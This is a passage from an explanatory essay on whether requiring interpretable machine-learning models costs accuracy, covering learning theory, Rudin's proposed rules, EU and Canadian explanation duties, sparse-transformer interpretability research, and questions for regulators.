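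Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis, however, uses risk, which depends on where someone sets the threshold between "yes" and "no". AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a threshold intended to catch at least 85 percent of heart attacks. At that threshold, both the glass-box model and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, mislabel about 31 percent of people, mostly through false alarms. Answering "no" for everybody would mislabel only 5.68 percent but would be useless for screening. Although the two models do equally well at this threshold, equal AUROC doesn't guarantee equal risk at every threshold.

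The result also covers only one kind of data, a survey with a few dozen meaningful features. Rudin expects interpretable models to do well on this kind of data, and the result is little evidence of how well they would do on images or text.

### A good model that is hard to find

ERM assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the lowest empirical risk. Real algorithms may fall short, and the shortfall is the optimization error:

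risk = lowest empirical risk in the class + optimization error + generalization error.

If the best short tree mislabels 10 percent of the training patients and the algorithm finds one that mislabels 14 percent, the optimization error is 0.04. Someone who sees only the 14 percent may blame short trees for errors caused by the algorithm's failure to find the best one.

Dziugaite and colleagues show how serious this can be with an example from a textbook that Ben-David co-wrote. A three-term DNF formula, short for disjunctive normal form, joins three lists of conditions with "or". For example, a rule might label a patient high risk if

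(old and feverish) or (confused and breathless) or (smoker and not vaccinated).

The same rule can also take the form of a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause takes one condition from each of the three brackets:

(old or confused or smoker) and (old or confused or not vaccinated) and (old or breathless or smoker) and (old or breathless or not vaccinated) and (feverish or confused or smoker) and (feverish or confused or not vaccinated) and (feverish or breathless or smoker) and (feverish or breathless or not vaccinated).

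The two versions always give the same answer. If all three brackets are false, each contains a false condition, and the clause made of those three conditions is false too. If any bracket is true, every clause contains a true condition. But the long version is harder to read and grows quickly. Three brackets with five conditions each produce 125 clauses.

If some three-term formula labels every patient correctly, an algorithm can learn the long version in polynomial time. With n yes/no features there are 2n possible conditions, counting negations, so there are at most (2n)³ clauses. The algorithm starts with all of these clauses and deletes every one that is false for some high-risk patient in the sample. It never deletes a clause of the correct formula, so the remaining list still rejects every low-risk patient. The running time grows roughly as n³ times the number of patients.

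Finding a short formula that fits the sample is much harder. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that it can be as hard as colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points match. They gave each point its own feature. For each point, they added a high-risk patient who has every feature except that one, and for each link, a low-risk patient who lacks only the two linked points' features.

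A valid colouring gives a formula with one bracket per colour, listing the features of all points that do *not* have that colour. Conversely, any short formula that fits these patients gives a valid colouring, in which each point takes the colour of a bracket that accepts its patient. Two linked points can't have the same colour, because a bracket that accepted both of their patients would also accept the low-risk patient for their link.

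Three-colouring is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. A fast learner for short formulas would give a fast randomized algorithm for three-colouring and every other problem in NP. That would mean RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Learning the long formula and then shortening it doesn't avoid this difficulty, because if the shortening were fast, the two steps together would be a fast learner for short formulas.

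The problem is hard in the worst case as the number of features, n, grows. With ten features there are only 59,049 possible brackets, which a computer can search. If the 46 features in the pneumonia records were all yes/no questions, there would be about 9 × 10²¹ possible brackets, while the long version would need fewer than 800,000 variables.

The short formula has one clear advantage, which is that it needs less data. If some formula in a finite class is always right, then

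m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for ERM to reach a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives the figures for ten features, with ε and δ both 0.05.

| | Short formula | Long formula |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the class | At most 3³⁰ | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ |
| Variables | 10 | Up to 8,000 |
| Examples that are enough | About 720 | About 111,000 |
| Known polynomial-time learner | No | Yes |

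Dziugaite and colleagues print slightly different bounds, which give about 2,460 and 59,900 examples, and they write d in the first one where they mean n. Their bounds also show that requiring the short formula greatly reduces the data needed. The requirement does not lower the attainable accuracy, but it can make learning infeasible.

### What the search costs in practice

Real datasets are rarely as hard as the colouring example, but searching for the best small model still takes time. An ordinary tree-building algorithm chooses the best first question, then the best question for each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. It can miss a good tree if two questions are useful only in combination. Algorithms for optimal sparse trees instead search for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size, using mathematical bounds to skip candidates that can't be the best.

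Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, benchmarked 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, optimal sparse trees took roughly a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees. They were considerably smaller but slightly less accurate. For a hospital that needs a tree to fit on one page, the smaller size may be worth the longer training time, particularly if it trains the model only once a year. The benchmark doesn't include black-box models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the hospital would gain, or how much training time it would save, by dropping the demand for interpretability.

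## Judging a rule that requires interpretable models

The analysis by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy can help judge rules that others have proposed or adopted about which models people may use, though they propose no such rule themselves. A rule that bans uninterpretable models restricts developers to H_I, so its effect on error depends on the approximation and estimation errors of H and H_I. Many existing rules, however, require only an explanation, which leaves H unchanged, at least formally.

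### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposed two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three if-then statements that use only age, sex and the number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS were about equally accurate. The first rule would therefore stop courts from using COMPAS.

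COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Publication would move it into H_I without changing its predictions, so the owner would lose a trade secret but the model would be just as accurate for defendants. To make up for lost licence fees, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public.

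The ban still allows a black box when the best interpretable model is clearly worse, so it doesn't assume that the accuracy gap is usually small. It does assume that somebody can establish "the same level of performance", which takes a lot of data. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10 percent of 1,000 test cases. The difference between their risks then has a margin of error of about two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With 100,000 cases, the margin is about 0.2 points. If the true difference is one point, the smaller test usually can't show whether the black box is better, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Rudin puts it on the organization that sells the black box. A workable rule would also need to state how large a difference still counts as equal.

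Equality can also depend on the amount of training data, as in the earlier break-even example. A finding that holds for a clinic today may not hold in ten years, when the clinic has more records.

The word "exists" causes a harder problem, because an accurate short formula may exist even if no fast algorithm can find it. A company that hardly searches won't find one either. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take a lot of computing and expertise, and that many organizations have no analysts trained to build them. Under the ban, a seller benefits from not searching unless an outsider finds the missing model. Under the reporting rule, the seller carries out the comparison and has a reason to do it badly, because any optimization error in its interpretable model widens the reported gap in the black box's favor. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep developers careful, but critics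 can check the result only if they can access the data.

For some narrow classes, an algorithm can show that the search was thorough. CORELS minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

and proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores lower. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when that rule removes at least one percentage point of training error. It took less than a minute on the Broward County data. A developer who reports such a result has shown that a better search over rule lists would not help, but an accurate tree or points system might still exist. The developer should also report λ, because a high value produces a shorter and less accurate list.

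When nobody yet knows the size of the gap, the reporting rule is the better place to start because it produces useful evidence whether the gap is large or small, much as the ten-model cardiovascular study did. Rudin also warns that too broad a ban could discourage companies from taking part in areas where machine learning would benefit society.

### Rules that require only an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

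A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The credit company later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

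A lender can therefore break this rule with a model from H_I, by explaining it badly, and may be able to comply with a neural network. The lender could rerun the network with a higher income or fewer missed payments and report when the decision changes. That report is exact for the changes it covers, because it comes from the network itself. Explaining the network with a simpler model that copies 90 percent of its decisions is less reliable. Rudin points out that the simpler model is wrong about the other 10 percent and may use different features even where it agrees. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude an explanation based on the wrong features. Rudin also doubts that what-if explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help a judge or doctor account for facts missing from the database.

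The court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must instead show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case.

The EU's AI Act imposes two further duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions and to design the system so that the deployer, the organization using it, can interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that the deployer must answer requests for an explanation, using information from the provider. Neither article lists permitted types of model. Article 13 comes closer to restricting H, because it could rule out a design whose output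 a bank can't interpret even with the instructions.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable of the AI Act. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 13, now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these systems, for which the original date was 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into products, Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* gives 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside Chapter III, so it may have applied since 2 August 2026. But the definition of a high-risk system is in Chapter III, so a deployer might argue that the right has no effect until the later date.

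Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), leaves more of the decision to banks and insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, allows explainability requirements to vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers. It tells institutions to consider other controls for black boxes and to have someone independent of the developers review each model. OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that the guideline "does not prohibit any specific modeling approaches", but the guideline suggests "pursuing a different modeling approach" as one response when a model is too risky. A bank could therefore be limited to a narrow H_I for mortgage refusals without facing any such limit when it forecasts how many customers will call.

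Duties to explain can also shrink the set of models indirectly. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, the philosopher Sina Fazelpour gives the example of doctors who need reliable confidence intervals with each prediction. The methods for producing these intervals have a firmer theoretical basis for linear and logistic models than for deep networks, so developers may switch to the simpler models. The test for a change in risk still applies, with H_E, the set of models that can meet the duty, in place of H_I.

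Fazelpour points out a limit to this argument. Many explanation methods work with any model, so if they satisfy an explanation duty, H_E equals H. H_E can also grow as researchers develop better methods for networks, whereas a limit of four questions per path always excludes the same trees. To find out how much an explanation duty reduces accuracy, a regulator would have to see which models companies stop using because of it.

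### A constraint on language models

Most of these rules concern predictions about people, but researchers have also tried restricting language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary, "dense" transformer are non-zero, so each neuron has a great many connections. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

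They measured capability by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when the rest of the model was frozen at its average activity. They considered a model more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections. One model's quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections.

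At about the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in the dense one. When Gao and colleagues allowed fewer non-zero weights in a model of fixed total size, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell.

The subset argument helps explain the effect of network size. A larger network can reproduce a smaller one by leaving its extra weights at zero, so its lowest possible loss is no higher than the smaller network's. The accuracy lost by limiting a model to, say, a million non-zero weights therefore depends on the size of the network the developer spreads them over.

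But larger networks need more computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Dziugaite and colleagues' formula has no term for this extra computing, and Rudin's ban sets no limit on it. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) cautions that the findings are not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

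It is also uncertain whether the circuits show what the models compute, though in one case the evidence is good. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that tracks nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the full model close a nested list incorrectly, and it did.

A 2026 replication on three tasks in ordinary English was less reassuring. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the result on the third was mixed. The search for circuits also found one for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit had only about 30 parts and was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. Another test used circuits found using only sentences about one man and one woman. On sentences about two people of the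 same gender, the full model usually chose the right pronoun, but many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

These results are evidence against the method for finding circuits, but they don't settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. The replication also set deleted parts to zero rather than to their average activity, which may have made its circuits less faithful.

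Anyone can enforce a limit on non-zero weights by counting them, but a low count doesn't show that a person understands the model. A judge can also admit a model to H_I because its circuit looks neat, even when the circuit misdescribes the model. A better test would have the developer use the circuit to predict how the full model will behave on new kinds of input chosen by someone else.

### Objections to relying on model accuracy

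Dziugaite and colleagues' comparison leaves out the gains from repairing data, which mattered most in Rudin's New York power-grid project. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s and results from a new manhole inspection programme. Interpreting the models also exposed false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models turned out to be sparse ones with meaningful features.

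It might therefore be fair to compare an interpretable model trained on repaired data with a black box trained on the original data, although a developer could also train a black box on the repaired data. The project is good evidence for using interpretable models during development and weaker evidence for requiring them in use. The case for requiring them is stronger where new errors keep entering the records and staff have to notice those errors. The evidence also comes from a single project, and no second team tried to repair the same data using only black boxes.

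Fazelpour objects that many models advise people who make the final decision, so the model's accuracy alone is the wrong measure. Suppose an opaque model mislabels 10 percent of patients and a readable one 12 percent. If doctors catch a tenth of the opaque model's mistakes and half of the readable model's, and never overrule a correct prediction, the final error rates are 9 and 6 percent. In this invented example, the less accurate model leads to better decisions. Fazelpour adds that updating a model can raise its overall accuracy while making it worse on the cases where its users had learned to trust it.

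The experimental evidence for this benefit is weak. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe one experiment in which people could follow a simple model's predictions more easily but did not make better decisions. In another, people using interpretable models became overconfident in predictions that were obviously wrong. Grote and Buchholz don't consider these results conclusive, because such studies mostly recruit students or online workers who have no experience with the model and little incentive to do well. A regulator could test for the benefit by giving each model to the professionals who would use it and comparing their decisions.

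Grote and Buchholz also dispute that choosing between accuracy and interpretability always requires a moral judgment. Sometimes a developer can have both, as with some models for structured data. In other cases, one clearly matters more for the task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment. Accuracy is clearly the priority there, even if nobody can follow how the model produces its predictions.

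This works less well when a gap in accuracy remains and both accuracy and interpretability matter. If an interpretable model would miss two more cancers in every thousand patients but let doctors notice faulty data, a better understanding of the models won't settle how to weigh the missed cancers against that benefit. Grote and Buchholz allow that some cases may have no purely technical solution, and they limit their argument to supervised learning.

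They also say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, and they list Dziugaite and colleagues among those who take it for granted. That listing is unfair, because Dziugaite and colleagues set out when the trade-off does and does not occur. No proof could establish a trade-off in every case, because the approximation gap is zero whenever H_I contains a best classifier. For a particular H_I and distribution, a proof may be easy, as it was for the trees that could use only one of two measurements.

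### Questions for a regulator

A regulator can take the following questions in order, since an early answer may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **What is the requirement for?** If people need to contest decisions, a duty to give faithful explanations may be enough. If staff need to find errors in the data, they may need a model they can read.
2. **Is the existing model complicated or only secret?** Publication, or inspection by a court, can solve the second problem without any change to the model.
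3. **Which models would qualify, and who decides?** The regulator should write down H_I and choose a judge who has no stake in the result and has not seen the training sample.
4. **How hard has anyone looked for a qualifying model?** The answer should cover the methods, the computing time and the experts involved, and outsiders should be able to try on the same data.
5. **How large is the accuracy gap where people will use the model?** Test data should come from that setting, with a stated margin of error, and the models should learn from as much data as local users will have.
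6. **Does the gap remain in practice?** A trial can compare the decisions that professionals make with each model, after the developers have repaired the data.
7. **Is the remaining cost worth paying?** This includes computing and staff time as well as extra errors, and the people who bear the errors may not be the ones who benefit from the explanations.
8. **When will the regulator check again?** More data can widen the gap, and better search methods can narrow it.
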